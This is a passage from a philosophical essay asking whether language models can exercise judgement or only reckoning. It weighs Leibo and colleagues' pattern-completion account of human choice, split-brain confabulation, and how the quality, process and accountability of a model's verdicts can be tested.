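The contrast between people and models also assumes that people do not judge by completing patterns. Leibo and colleagues question this by extending their pattern-completion account of norms to human decisions in general. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana, and her current thoughts include "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples". The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple, so she does. If she also recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation changes and she eats the banana.

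The model contains no number for how much Alice wants anything. Leibo and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because a good enough predictor, given the text "The goal is to maximise the score", will continue with a move that maximises the score. They think the theory can therefore explain everything that reward-based theories can, with one fewer assumption.

They also cite patients who had their brain hemispheres surgically separated to treat epilepsy. Researchers can give the right hemisphere one reason to act and show the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, a different one. When asked why they are acting, the patients confidently give a reason that fits what the left hemisphere saw. This is good evidence that people sometimes make up plausible explanations, which critics treat as a fault peculiar to language models, but weaker evidence that people make their decisions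 by the same process.

Leibo and colleagues offer their model as useful, not as a discovery of how people really work, and they accept that theories based on reward can account for the same facts. Their proposal therefore shows that we can describe human decisions as pattern completion. This challenges the view that pattern completion is obviously incompatible with judgement, but it doesn't show that people and language models are alike.

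The critics' best reply is that a living person's hunger is a condition of the body that will get worse if she doesn't eat, so the apple matters to her, whereas Alice's hunger in the model is a sentence that makes some continuations more likely than others. Quattrociocchi and colleagues trace much of human motivation to such bodily needs, including self-preservation. Even if people choose by pattern completion, Smith could still say that a judge must have something at stake in the choice.

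### A standard that people often miss

Smith's standard is hard for people to meet too. Much human work is close to reckoning, and people who are fully capable of judgement often decide carelessly or selfishly. Smith accepted this and called judgement the standard to which human thinking should aspire. But because many human decisions fall short of that standard, it is a poor guide to which decisions people should keep for themselves.

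His other great fear was that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that require judgement. The warning is useful only if people can tell which situations those are. Moral theories differ on this. For a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best total consequences, a difficult moral question may be largely a calculation. Thomas Hobbes went further and wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning". Ideas of intelligence also change as machines improve. People once admired feats of mental arithmetic as genius, but thought less of them after machines could calculate.

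A defender of Smith can say that an ideal still applies to those who fall short of it. Dr Dean, who prescribed steroids to avoid staying late, can be ashamed of it, and colleagues can appeal to what a doctor ought to care about, which they can't do with a thermostat. That difference is real, but it doesn't help the patient on an evening when Dr Dean doesn't care. The patient might reasonably prefer a model that cares about nothing if it would have made fewer harmful mistakes. Defining judgement can't show whether it would, because that depends on how often the doctor and the model make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

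### Quality, process and responsibility

Much of this dispute mixes three questions: whether a system's verdicts are as good as a competent judge's, whether it reaches them by the right kind of process, and whether anyone is accountable for them. The answers can differ, since a medical student who copies a correct diagnosis from a classmate reaches a good verdict by a bad process and is still accountable for it.

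Experiments can measure the quality of a model's verdicts if there is a standard to compare them with. The 85 to 97 per cent agreement with NewsGuard on unreliable sites is such a measure, to the extent that NewsGuard's ratings are right. The figures are for models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Experiments can also reveal part of the process. Paired cases, like those with the couch and the lamp, show which facts change a verdict. Researchers can alter activity inside the network to find out what information the verdict depends on. Millière and Buckner expect such methods to help settle disputes that studying behaviour alone can't. For example, the methods could show whether a model rejects a newspaper because of the paper's record of errors or because of its politics.

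It is much less clear what experiment could show that the verdict matters to the model. A model's statement that it cares is poor evidence, because it learned to write from people who care and say so. Instructed models also fail to apply facts they have learned. That doesn't settle the question either, since people who care a great deal about the outcome also overlook things they know.

Testing a model cannot establish who is accountable for its verdicts, because that depends on laws, contracts and professional rules. People can be accountable for verdicts they didn't reach, as an editor is accountable for a reporter's story. A clinic that lets a model write prescriptions could measure how often they are right and examine which symptoms they depend on. It would still have to decide whether the doctor who signs them, the clinic or the developer must answer to a patient who is harmed.
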